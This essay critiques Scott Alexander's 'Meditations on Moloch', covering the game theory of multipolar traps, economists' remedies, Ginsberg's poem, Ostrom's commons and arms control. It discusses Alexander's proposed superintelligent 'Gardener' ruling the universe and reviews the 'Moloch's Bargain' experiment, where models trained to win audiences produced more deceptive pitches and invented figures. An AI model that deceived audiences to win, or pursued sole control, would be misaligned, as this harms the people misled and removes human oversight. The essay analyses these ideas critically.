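# Criticisms of the Moloch Worldview: Vagueness, Fatalism and the Singleton Solution

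## What the Moloch essay argues

"Meditations on Moloch" is a long essay about outcomes that nobody wants but everybody helps bring about. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. Countries that would all rather disarm keep buying missiles, and scientists who know that their statistical methods are poor keep using them. Alexander blames such outcomes on what he calls Moloch, competition that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves no one better off. He thinks this competition will eventually destroy everything people care about unless a single power friendly to human values takes charge of the whole universe. He thinks a superintelligent AI could be that power.

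The name Moloch comes from the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), where the word occurs 39 times according to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025). Alexander borrowed it because picturing the system as a person with a will makes it obvious that no such person exists.

Many of the essay's readers are people who worry about AI. In his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes it in the "rationalist canon", the shared reading of the online community around the forum LessWrong. The name Moloch is more widely known than the essay. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest projects for six months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed signatories for *Why They're Worried*, and report that the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, blamed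 Moloch by name for the race between the companies. They credit the figure to Ginsberg, but El and Zou (2025) cite Alexander in *Moloch's Bargain*. El and Zou trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing.

### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest example is a story about a thousand competing fish farms that share a lake. He first told it in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm produces waste that costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300 a month to run.

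If *k* farms run filters, the other 1,000 − *k* pollute, which costs every farm 1,000 − *k* dollars. A polluting farm keeps 1,000 − (1,000 − *k*) = *k* dollars. A filtering farm also pays $300 for its filter, so it keeps *k* − 300 dollars. Together, the thousand farms keep 700*k* dollars.

| Farms with filters (*k*) | A filtering farm earns | A polluting farm earns | The whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
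| 1,000 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 999 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 600 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 300 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |

If *j* of the other 999 farmers run filters, a farmer who pollutes earns *j* dollars. A farmer who filters raises the number of filters to *j* + 1 and earns *j* + 1 − 300, or *j* − 299. Polluting therefore earns $299 more, whatever *j* is. (The gain is not the full $300 because the farm's own waste costs it a dollar.) So a farmer who cares only about profit pollutes, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, each farm earns nothing, when each could have earned $700 if all had filtered. This happens because switching off a filter gains the owner $299 but costs the other 999 farms $1 each.

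In the story, a farmer called Steve is the first to switch off his filter, and he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others copy him. By the time four hundred filters are off, Steve earns only $600, less than he made when everyone filtered, so he proposes a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the others start switching off their filters again. The pact is as weak as the original arrangement because each farmer earns the most by breaking it while everyone else keeps it.

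Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who pollutes. On the figures above, any fine of more than $299 a month would be enough, since filtering would then pay better than polluting. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because water carries waste across property lines. His real example is the northern cod fishery off Canada, where no fisherman would cut back for fear that rivals would catch the fish he left, and the fishery collapsed.

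The two-person version is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Testifying shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other one does, but if both testify, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Mutual testimony is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. A lake with no filters is also an equilibrium, since a farmer who installed one alone would lose $299. Every farmer would prefer a lake where everyone uses a filter, but that isn't an equilibrium. Alexander calls such a situation a multipolar trap, in which several competitors each make their own best move and end up with a result they all like less than one they could reach together.

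### Four kinds of case

The lake is the third of the essay's fourteen examples. The blogger José Luis Ricón, in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, describes Molochian situations in general as prisoner's dilemmas, in which people can see the better outcome and still do best by defecting. That description fits the lake and the essay's first example, the prisoner's dilemma itself. Several of the others work differently, which affects what could stop them.

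Some of the examples work by selection, which doesn't require anyone to choose anything. Alexander imagines rats on an island with plenty of food, who spend their spare time making art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend longer foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. After enough generations no rat makes art, even if no individual rat ever changed its mind. A prisoner's dilemma leaves the same players worse off, but selection replaces the players, and the survivors may not miss what was lost. Alexander also includes the spread of farming here, since farming peoples displaced foragers whether or not farming made for a better life, and cancer, in which cells that put their resources into copying themselves outgrow the rest. His garment manufacturer example combines both mechanisms. The manufacturer would like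 to pay the workers more but cannot trust rivals to do the same, as in the lake example, and a firm that pays more anyway goes bankrupt, much as the rats who kept making art died out.

Arms races have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but each side wants to be ahead of the other, so their efforts cancel out and the stakes can keep rising. By Alexander's figures, countries spend 5% to 30% of their budgets on defence and mostly end up about as safe relative to each other as before. He describes the same pattern among families who take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and among governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract the same businesses. The dollar auction is a parlour game with the same pattern. The runner-up has to pay as well as the winner, so two bidders who each hate to lose their stake can bid a one-dollar bill up to $10.

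Alexander sets the last four examples, education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress, apart from the first ten. In these four, some outside force, usually social stigma, prevents a race to the bottom, but waste remains that nobody can stop. No scientist gains by being the first to adopt stricter statistics, which yield fewer striking results, and no journal gains by being the first to print negative findings. Members of Congress please their own districts at the expense of the country, so Congress can have 9% approval even though its members' own constituents mostly approve of them. In the lake example, a fish farmer who knew that everyone else was filtering would still pollute, but Alexander says that scientists would adopt the new methods once everybody else had, so the difficulty is in getting everyone to switch. He gives a grimmer version of this problem at the start of the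 essay, with a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses. All the citizens hate the rule but obey it because they fear each other.

### From the examples to the Gardener

Alexander doesn't number his steps, but his argument from these examples comes down to four premises and a conclusion. The conclusion is counted here as a fifth premise because so much of the later dispute is about it.

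1. Under intense competition, those who sacrifice a value for an advantage displace those who do not.
2. Four things restrain this: spare resources, physical limits, markets and elections that reward serving people, and coordination.
3. Technology weakens the restraints.
4. A local refuge fails, because outsiders go on competing.
5. So only a "Gardener" over the whole universe, perhaps a superintelligent AI, can protect human values.

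The first premise generalises from the example of the rats. Zvi Mowshowitz, summarising the argument in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, adds that indifference is enough to do the damage, because anything people value takes up resources. A competitor that pursues one goal as hard as it can will therefore take resources away from everything that doesn't help with that goal.

Alexander spends much of the essay explaining why competition hasn't already reduced life to subsistence level. The first restraint is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals there feast until their numbers catch up with the food, and he thinks humanity is living through such a period now. The economist Robin Hanson calls it the "dream time". The second restraint is physical limits. A slave owner who starved his slaves would get less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable past a certain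 point. The third is that some competitions reward giving people what they want. An Ethiopian coffee plantation competing to survive still has to make coffee good enough for Americans to buy and pay wages high enough for Ethiopians to work there.

Alexander calls these three reasons for hope "bad" because each depends on circumstances that could change. The good reason is coordination, by which he means an agreement with some means of enforcing it. The clearest example is government, whose laws are backed by violence, but he also counts guilds, religions, friendships and students' habit of shunning cheaters. However, the people who run such institutions also compete with each other for votes, jobs and prestige, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own.

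For the third premise, Alexander considers each restraint in turn. Drugs and machines get round the limits of the body. Minds that can copy themselves, as software could, would multiply until they had used up any surplus. Markets stop serving people once robots do every job better and more cheaply, because people without wages are no use to firms as workers or customers. Elections stop serving people as the techniques of persuasion improve. Alexander's view of coordination is more mixed. He grants that the internet helps people to organise, but he also sees technology creating trade that no authority can trace or stop. Coordination also requires those coordinating to hold most of the force, which they could not do if a superintelligence were acting against them. He sees two likely endings. In one, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence turns everything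 into some arbitrary product such as paper clips. In the other, from Hanson, software copies of human minds edit themselves for competitiveness until they have cut out love, art and perhaps consciousness.

Warg Franklin, a neoreactionary blogger, had proposed that one society could opt out by using strong authority and binding tradition to control capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas within its borders. Alexander admires Franklin's analysis but rejects the plan. The community might ban dangerous research and subordinate its markets to human needs, but its neighbours would not. It could then lose to them, start competing as they do, or spend more and more of its wealth on defences. Alexander expects that no defences would keep out every foreign army, disease, idea and cheaper product.

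Alexander writes that the only way out is "to install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He thinks this is possible because of an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine more intelligent than its makers could design an even more intelligent one, and this cycle might run so fast that the first system to enter it would stay permanently ahead of its rivals. Alexander's solution depends on one system pulling far ahead and on that system sharing human values. He thinks humanity would be "super-doomed" if several competing systems became superintelligent at once.

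Alexander expresses misgivings about rule from above well before he introduces the Gardener. He considers the argument for monarchy that a king who has already won every contest has no reason to sacrifice anything to win another. His counterexample is the emperor Caligula, who had that freedom and was not a benevolent planner. He describes the choice between liberty and authority as "a tradeoff between discoordination and tyranny", with Stalin as the danger at one end and every possible multipolar trap at the other. He mentions the American answer of several levels of government and checks and balances, but calls the general problem really hard and doesn't pursue it further. Carlsmith thinks that by the end of the essay Alexander nonetheless wants what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making agency.

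Alexander also hedges near the end, where he introduces a second god, Elua. He takes the name from the *Kushiel* fantasy novels, and Elua stands for art, love, kindness and the other things that, by the logic of the rats, competition should have destroyed long ago. "But somehow Elua is still here", Alexander writes, adding that no one knows exactly how, but that the gods who oppose Elua keep meeting with unfortunate accidents. Carlsmith reads this as softening the essay's pessimism by suggesting that goodness may have some power of its own that people could begin to trust. But Alexander concludes that only another god can kill Moloch, and that Elua needs human help to do it.

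## Is Moloch a catch-all, and does it hide political choices?

A reader can accept that the fish farmers are in a trap and still doubt that Las Vegas has the same problem. Alexander describes looking down on the city from a tower and seeing Moloch, because he could think of no philosophy that would endorse putting a civilisation's resources into casinos in a desert. But a gambler isn't giving anything up to get ahead of other gamblers, and Alexander himself partly attributes the casinos to a quirk in the brain's reward system.

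José Luis Ricón, on Nintil, thinks Alexander is "mixing different problems" throughout. He lists four things Moloch might refer to: people may not know that a better outcome exists, they may choose poor means to their ends, they may face incentives that turn sensible choices into a bad result, or human biology may be at fault. He attributes Las Vegas mostly to biology and the dollar auction to ignorance, since the bidders don't see where the game leads. Explaining the auction to them could end it, but an explanation wouldn't save the lake, because the fish farmers already understand their position.

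In a post also called *Moloch*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found another example that doesn't fit with the others. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers sick. The growers can get away with this only while the customers don't know, so Armstrong's remedy is publicity. He points out that journalists could easily sell a story about poisoned food.

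Ricón suspects that mixing these problems together also makes them look worse than they do separately. Alexander groups problems that some people already know how to deal with, such as polluted lakes, with ones that nobody yet does, such as a hostile superintelligence. The familiar problems then seem to lead straight to the unsolved ones.

Some LessWrong readers easily found a single idea in the essay. One described it as competitors sacrificing their own values for a lead that lasts only until the others do the same. That definition is usable, but it excludes Las Vegas and the pesticide example, in which the growers sacrifice their customers' health rather than anything of their own.

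### What economists would say about the lake

Another LessWrong commenter complained that the essay leaves readers unaware that economists work on these problems with better tools. Economists call the damage a polluting farm does to its neighbours an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. In the lake example, that cost is $999 a month, $1 for each of the other farms. A Pigouvian tax charges the polluter that amount.

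The tax resembles the King of the Lake's threat, since he could get the same filters installed with any fine above $299, but the two can lead to different results when filters cost some farms more than others. Suppose one farm could only use a filter costing $1,500 a month. Its waste does $1,000 of damage in all, so the lake as a whole earns more if that farm pollutes. Under the tax, the farm would pollute and pay, but if the king banned pollution outright, the lake would lose $500 a month.

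The commenter's example was ownership. Alexander uses the lake story to argue against libertarians, and calls it close to the core of his objection to them, while economists use the same story to argue for making fisheries private property. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't stop waste from drifting between them, but one company that owned all thousand farms would bear the full $1,000 of damage from each farm and would profit by spending $300 per farm to prevent it. So the story supports a regulator, a tax or a single owner, depending on details that the word "Moloch" doesn't convey.

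Ricón prefers a contract, agreed in court, that requires the farmers to install filters but binds them only if everyone signs. Mike could profit from staying out of Steve's pact because it went ahead without him. Under Ricón's contract, a farmer who stays out earns nothing, while one who signs can expect $700. Once the contract takes effect, the court fines anyone who cheats.

But as Ricón recognizes, one stubborn farmer can refuse to sign until each of the others pays him some amount *P*. He would then earn 700 + 999*P* dollars and the others 700 − *P*. The farmers' combined earnings are $700,000 whatever *P* is, but since the others would earn nothing without an agreement, he could in principle hold out for nearly all of it. Economists can calculate the gain from agreement, but somebody still has to decide who owns the water, and a court would have to decide whether the farmer ever had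 a right to pollute.

### Could anything count against it?

Parts of the essay come close to fitting every possible outcome, which would leave them unable to predict any. If competition destroys something valuable, Alexander can blame Moloch. If the valuable thing survives, he can say that humanity is living through a lucky period of plenty, or that Elua is mysteriously still here. He also says that competitors lose all their other values when competition is "sufficiently intense", but without a way to measure intensity beforehand, any surviving value can be explained by saying the competition wasn't intense enough. He forecasts that technology will eventually remove the restraints but gives no date.

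The charge doesn't apply to everything he wrote, because some of his claims could turn out false. His account of the coffee plantation implies that wages and conditions will fall if a baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job. He also claims that governments race to cut taxes and regulations. Ricón cites research that found no such race in air pollution or environmental certification, but some evidence of one in employment protection. He concludes that whether there is a race to the bottom is an empirical question that has to be answered case by case.

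A testable claim about a particular case has to specify who is competing, which value they are trading away, how large an advantage they get for it and why they can't agree to stop. In the lake example, a thousand farmers compete, they trade away clean water, each gains $299 a month by polluting, and they can't agree to stop because nobody can punish a cheat. The claim would be wrong if polluters earned no more than their neighbours, or if most farmers kept filtering for years with nobody enforcing it. If a reliable fine were introduced and the pollution continued, the explanation for why agreement had failed would be wrong.

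### The test in "Moloch's Bargain"

The first three of these come from an experiment by El and Zou. They gave two open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and told them to turn these into sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts while staying faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of twenty picked the one it preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items in each field for specific kinds of misconduct.

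The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged before training and after text feedback. The last column shows the relative change, averaged over both models and both methods, in a repeat of the experiment with a different simulated audience.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama | Change in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +18.0% |
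| Populist language in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +19.3% |
| Invented figures in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 0.0% |
| Invented figures on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% | −5.7% |

In the main experiment, misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and check. The tenth was a large exception, as Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures, the opposite of what the bargain predicts.

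The best-known result, a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, is weaker than it sounds. The two numbers come from different versions of Llama. One gained 6.3 percentage points over an even split and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the text-feedback version gained 5.9 points and raised misrepresentation by 14.0%, or about three more flagged pitches in a thousand. In two of its three passes over the pitches, GPT-4o flagged the same number from the trained and untrained models. The finding that Qwen's invented figures on social media tripled is much better supported, since the increase showed up in all three passes.

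The audience is another weak point. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty people, working from biographies of characters that included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou repeated the test with plain demographic profiles, only the rises in populism and misrepresentation held up well. They also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and the trained Llama's version won 520 of 925 choices, so the persuasion carried over to humans. That doesn't show whether humans would have rewarded the dishonest pitches in particular, since real customers can check facts and punish a seller who makes them up. The checks are also narrow. The disinformation check counts only messages with numbers missing from the source, so it includes raising a death toll from 78 to 80 but not a misleading story without numbers.

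The experiment gives moderate support to Alexander's first premise, that competitors who sacrifice a value gain by it, but it doesn't show a multipolar trap. If two sellers both trained their models, they would presumably split the market evenly again, with more deception than before, as in an arms race. But the simulated sellers had no chance to make an agreement, so the experiment couldn't show why one would fail. False claims also harm customers more than sellers.

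### Defences of the essay

One admirer on LessWrong calls it a category mistake to analyse "Meditations on Moloch" as an argument, because the essay works as a myth that gets people to notice a kind of problem and want to do something about it. Another LessWrong reader would bet that it is among the five posts from that community that did the most good. The commenter who preferred economics replied that a myth works just as well for a falsehood as for a truth. Reading the essay as a myth also leaves Alexander's ending unsupported, since without an argument it gives no reason to believe that only a Gardener can save human values.

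Others defend Moloch as a restatement of well-known game theory. That is fair for the lake example, where the payoffs mean the farmers will pollute. But game theory alone can't show how much of the world has such payoffs, or whether technology will make them more common, and Alexander's pessimism depends on both. Armstrong's response seems more useful. He thought the idea was interesting enough to research, under a duller name.

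### Bad outcomes that somebody wants

Alexander writes that he knows of nobody who thinks corporate welfare is a good idea in principle, yet the US government spends around $100 billion a year on it. Ricón replies that the corporations and their employees like it very much. Politicians may believe they are protecting jobs, and many voters are happy for farmers to get help. He similarly objects to the example of the garment manufacturer who would pay his workers more if his rivals did too. In Ricón's view, real sweatshop owners don't seem to care that much about their workers, so low wages reflect what the owners want.

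If he is right, these are conflicts of interest rather than traps. Everyone on the lake would gain from a rule that made everyone filter, but abolishing a subsidy takes money from whoever receives it. The recipients have no reason to sign an enforceable agreement to end it, so their opponents have to outvote them or buy them off. Sweatshop workers, similarly, may need a union or a minimum wage law that their employers oppose.

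The line between a coordination problem and a conflict of interest isn't always sharp. Subsidies of $100 billion a year cost each American roughly $300, which is hardly worth a trip to Washington, while a firm that receives millions can afford a lobbyist. Taxpayers therefore have a coordination problem among themselves, within their larger conflict with the subsidized firms. One could test whether competition really traps manufacturers by offering them a binding industry-wide wage, which the trapped ones would welcome and the others would lobby against. Even then, customers might lose, since they would pay more for their clothes.

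Calling a conflict a trap suggests that everyone is on the same side and only the system is at fault. The political effect is that people don't ask who benefits from the present arrangement.

### Ginsberg's Moloch

Many people in "Howl" profit from Moloch. Ginsberg gives him running money for blood, ten armies for fingers and a soul of "electricity and banks". He is also a prison, a Congress and a judge. Jairus Banaji, in Historical Materialism's *Allen Ginsberg*, reads "heavy judger of men" as a reference to the 1953 execution of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a US court had convicted of spying for the Soviet Union. But Moloch is also inside people. One of his names is the Mind, and the speaker complains that Moloch entered him early. People break their backs lifting Moloch to Heaven, and the speaker says he abandons him.

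In Banaji's Marxist reading, Ginsberg's Moloch represents capitalism as a whole, including its factories and its military state. Marx himself, in an 1862 manuscript, compared capital that earns compound interest to a Moloch demanding the whole world as a sacrifice. Ginsberg gives a different source in his notes, the monstrous machine in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927). An essay in Beatdom, a magazine about the Beat writers, extends Moloch to the police who arrested gay men and the hospitals that gave patients insulin shocks, and treats both as ways of keeping people in line for capitalism.

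Alexander grants that capitalism is a big part of the poem's Moloch but says it "doesn't quite fit". He asks what capitalism has to do with a fate that is "a cloud of sexless hydrogen". Banaji's reading can probably explain that line, since a poet writing about a military state in 1955 would have had the hydrogen bomb in mind. The lines about the mind give Alexander a better case. A critical essay on the website Modern American Poetry asks whether Ginsberg's target is capitalism, industry, aggression, reason or the denial of religion, and calls his list of charges a "catch-all bill of indictment", the same complaint critics have made about Alexander's Moloch.

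The same essay says Ginsberg depicts a society so overwhelming that individual agency disappears. That description fits Alexander's version better, because his Moloch has nobody in charge, while Ginsberg's banks, courts and asylums are run by people whom a reader can blame or replace.

### Who is responsible

The sociologist Mark Carrigan asked in a 2023 blog post why people who fear that AGI could wipe out humanity avoid the subject of capitalism. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He had watched an interview in which Max Tegmark explained the race between AI companies by saying that Moloch is tricking us and that "we still have no choice but to fall for it". Carrigan noticed that Tegmark often said "Moloch" where another speaker would have said capitalist competition, and at other times used it almost mystically to explain away people's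 destructive motives. A political economist would ask who owns the companies, what their investors expect and which laws let them carry on.

Carrigan suspects that Tegmark really believes in Moloch as a force in the world, but that is a lot to conclude from one interview. Tegmark's institute had just asked the companies to pause, which would be odd if he thought they had no choice. Still, his wording is fatalistic, and a chief executive could use it as an excuse.

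Honest Signals' *Of Marx and Moloch* is a first-person account by a socialist who started out with a similar suspicion of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought its members overlooked capitalism as the root cause of poverty because they had done well under it. He writes that his attempt to convert them backfired completely.

AlgorithmWatch makes a broader version of the charge in its 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. It accuses people who talk about AGI, hopeful and fearful alike, of technological determinism. It says they start by assuming that AGI might come and soon treat its arrival as a fact that policy has to work around, rather than an outcome that policy could promote or prevent. The paper doesn't mention Moloch, and its targets include effective altruism and much of Silicon Valley. But the description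 fits the end of Alexander's essay, where he says that humanity is going to lift something to Heaven very soon and that the only open question is what. It also fits his comparison of institutions to rivers, whose course anyone can predict from the terrain. He allows that people can dig canals, but only when they have an incentive to, and Ricón objects that wanting to solve a problem is an incentive.

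There are good replies to the charge that Moloch is just a polite name for capitalism. One side in the Cold War arms race was communist, and herders can overgraze a shared pasture in an economy with no banks. Replacing private AI companies with government laboratories might only turn a race for profit into a race for power. Alexander also writes that Marx, as far as he can tell, understood very well that competition forces employers to act as they do, and that people who reduce this point to greedy capitalists do him a disservice. His opinion of Marx soon fell. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), written that September about Peter Singer's short book on Marx, he found Marx "even worse than I thought", largely because Marx had so little to say about how to run a communist state, which is an objection to Marx's remedy rather than his diagnosis.

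The remaining question is who is to blame. Alexander writes that under intense competition "business practices are set by Moloch" and nobody else has any choice. Ricón answers that people set them. Explaining a pressure doesn't excuse everyone who gives in to it, and how far it excuses them depends largely on what they would lose by refusing. In the country of electric shocks, a person who refuses dies, and a garment firm that pays decent wages may go bankrupt. Steve, by contrast, was clearing $700 a month and nobody was undercutting him when he became the first on the lake to switch off his filter, which made him another $299.

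It also depends on who can change the rules. El and Zou found a small example when they tried to train one of OpenAI's models in the same way. The company's system rejected the election job as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media jobs. OpenAI had decided to turn away one kind of business and accept the other two, despite having plenty of competitors.

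## How often competitors have managed to cooperate

OpenAI could presumably afford to turn work away because competition hadn't left it so poor that every lost job threatened its survival. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most competitors are in a similar position. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he argues that readers who despair assume competitors must make every sacrifice that would strengthen them or lose to a rival who does. That would be roughly true under perfect competition, but few real markets come close to it. In a perfectly competitive market, many firms sell an identical product, anyone can enter and everyone knows every price, so the price falls to the cost of making one more unit and a firm that spends anything on kindness loses money.

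Mowshowitz answers the essay's examples in a line each, some more convincingly than others. He replies that most employers pay more than the minimum wage, that local governments keep passing rules businesses dislike, and that scientists have exposed their own field's poor statistics and begun to raise its standards. He concedes the example of Congress ("Can't win them all"). He also points out that the United States has long complained about how little its allies spend on defence. Their low spending doesn't look like an arms race, but it may be a different coordination problem, in which each ally hopes the others will pay.

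A larger difficulty is that Alexander expects the traps to close as technology improves and didn't say they already had. Mowshowitz concedes that his examples wouldn't help against an AGI or anything else that pursued a goal as powerfully. He objects to people who talk as if the traps had already closed.

### Farmers who meet every month

The fish farmers differ from the two prisoners in that they face the same choice every month. Suppose they all agree to filter until somebody stops, and then never to filter again. A cheat earns $999 in the first month and nothing afterwards, while an honest farmer earns $700 every month. If a dollar due next month is worth δ dollars today, the honest farmer's income is worth 700 + 700δ + 700δ² + …, which adds up to 700/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when

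700/(1 − δ) ≥ 999, or δ ≥ 299/999 ≈ 0.30.

So cheating pays only for a farmer who values a dollar next month at less than 30 cents today, perhaps because he is about to sell the farm.

With a thousand farms, though, this agreement is fragile. One polluter lowers each neighbour's income from $700 to $699, which nobody would notice among the ordinary ups and downs of fishing. If each filter also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in a given month, and the farmers mistake breakdowns for cheating, the agreement has only a 37% chance of surviving its first month. To punish a man who costs each of them $1 a month, 999 farmers would each have to give up $699 a month. They would do better to ignore him, so the threat of punishment won't deter a cheat who expects them to do that.

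Wilberg (2025), in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, proposes a model in which cooperation does even worse. A very large population consists of cooperators and defectors, who never change their behaviour. They meet in random pairs, play one prisoner's dilemma and have offspring in proportion to their winnings. If *x* is the share of cooperators, and *C* and *D* are the average winnings of cooperators and defectors, the share changes at the rate

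d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*C* − *D*).

A defector does better than a cooperator against any opponent, so *C* − *D* is always negative. Unless everyone cooperates at the start, cooperators dwindle towards zero. Wilberg thinks this model fits the rats and the cancer cells better than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma does, because it describes a process that continues until nothing is left to sacrifice.

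The result depends on individuals with fixed habits meeting at random. A cooperator in this model can't remember who cheated or avoid them. Suppose two cooperators win 3 each, two defectors win 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator wins 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. If more than half of all meetings were guaranteed to pair individuals of the same type, and the rest stayed random, cooperators would win more on average and take over the population. Wilberg agrees that memory and geography can sustain cooperation in such models. Choosing whom to deal with wouldn't help on the lake, however, because each farm's waste reaches every other farm.

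Wilberg also replies to optimists such as Mowshowitz that the cooperation they point to may only reflect a temporary surplus, like the whale on the ocean floor. He wonders whether the best examples all come from the modern era, with its fossil fuels.

### Five centuries of shared pasture

A much older example comes from Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, where villagers formed an association in 1483 to regulate the high pastures, forests and wasteland they held in common. The incentives resembled those on the lake, since each family would gain by grazing another cow while everyone would share the damage to the grass. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter. The official who caught offenders kept half of the fines. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no right to the pasture.

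The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, describes Törbel in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The villagers were still using the winter rule in the twentieth century. They had limited their population by marrying late, staying single and emigrating, whereas Alexander's rats failed to limit theirs. Emigration requires somewhere else to go, but a lucky period of plenty does not easily explain how a poor farming village looked after its pasture for centuries before fossil fuels. Törbel also lasted as a local refuge, contrary to Alexander's fourth premise, although no neighbour was trying to conquer it with better technology.

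Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived commons in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines, and drew up eight "design principles" that the successful ones tended to share:

1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The users, or people who answer to them, watch for cheating.
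5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. The users have a cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments let the users organise themselves.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups within bigger ones.

The fourth and fifth would fix much of what was wrong with the farmers' agreement. A small fine punishes only the cheat, and a broken filter doesn't end the arrangement. *The Environmental Optimism of Elinor Ostrom* (Jenkins, Simmons and Wardle, 2020) quotes at length from Ostrom's Nobel lecture, in which she said that many studies had failed to support older theories of "rational, but helpless, individuals who are trapped in social dilemmas".

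Her case studies show that people can escape such traps, but not how often they do, because she chose many of them for having succeeded. She also describes failures, including two Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where large and small operators competed for the same fish and never agreed on effective limits. In California, nearly 500 parties were pumping groundwater from the West Basin near Los Angeles about three times as fast as nature replaced it. They agreed to cut back in 1961, after 16 years of lawsuits and negotiation. Attempts to copy this settlement in San Bernardino County failed. The county is much larger, it may contain several separate basins, and the pumpers there had no comparable forum for working out the rules themselves.

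### Weapons and the ozone layer

The Californians had a judge who could impose a settlement if they didn't reach one. Countries in an arms race have no such judge, yet the number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*) to about 12,187 in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the rivalry had eased, so two treaties that the superpowers signed before the collapse are better evidence that enemies can agree. The 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons.

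The recent record is worse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. That month, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and by December no negotiations had begun. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their countries have held a formal dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results.

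The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, the ninth yearly increase in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

An agreement can also remain in force while one side secretly violates it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of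 its former managers, later said he had believed the Americans were doing the same, although President Nixon had ended their offensive programme in 1969.

Inspections seem an obvious remedy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why countries so often refuse them. In their model, a state can try to arm in secret at a cost of *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and success is worth *G* more than having the deal collapse. A rival without inspectors detects a failed attempt with probability τ. If the attempt succeeds or the rival detects it, the deal collapses and the state loses its reward for complying, which can be at most *S*, the total the two sides save by avoiding a race. With δ again standing for the value of the future, a deal is possible only if

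δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is a cheat's expected loss and the right side is his expected gain. Inspections help by raising the chance of detection. But an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to allow enough inspection to expose cheating but not so much that the inspected side becomes vulnerable, and often no level of inspection meets both conditions.

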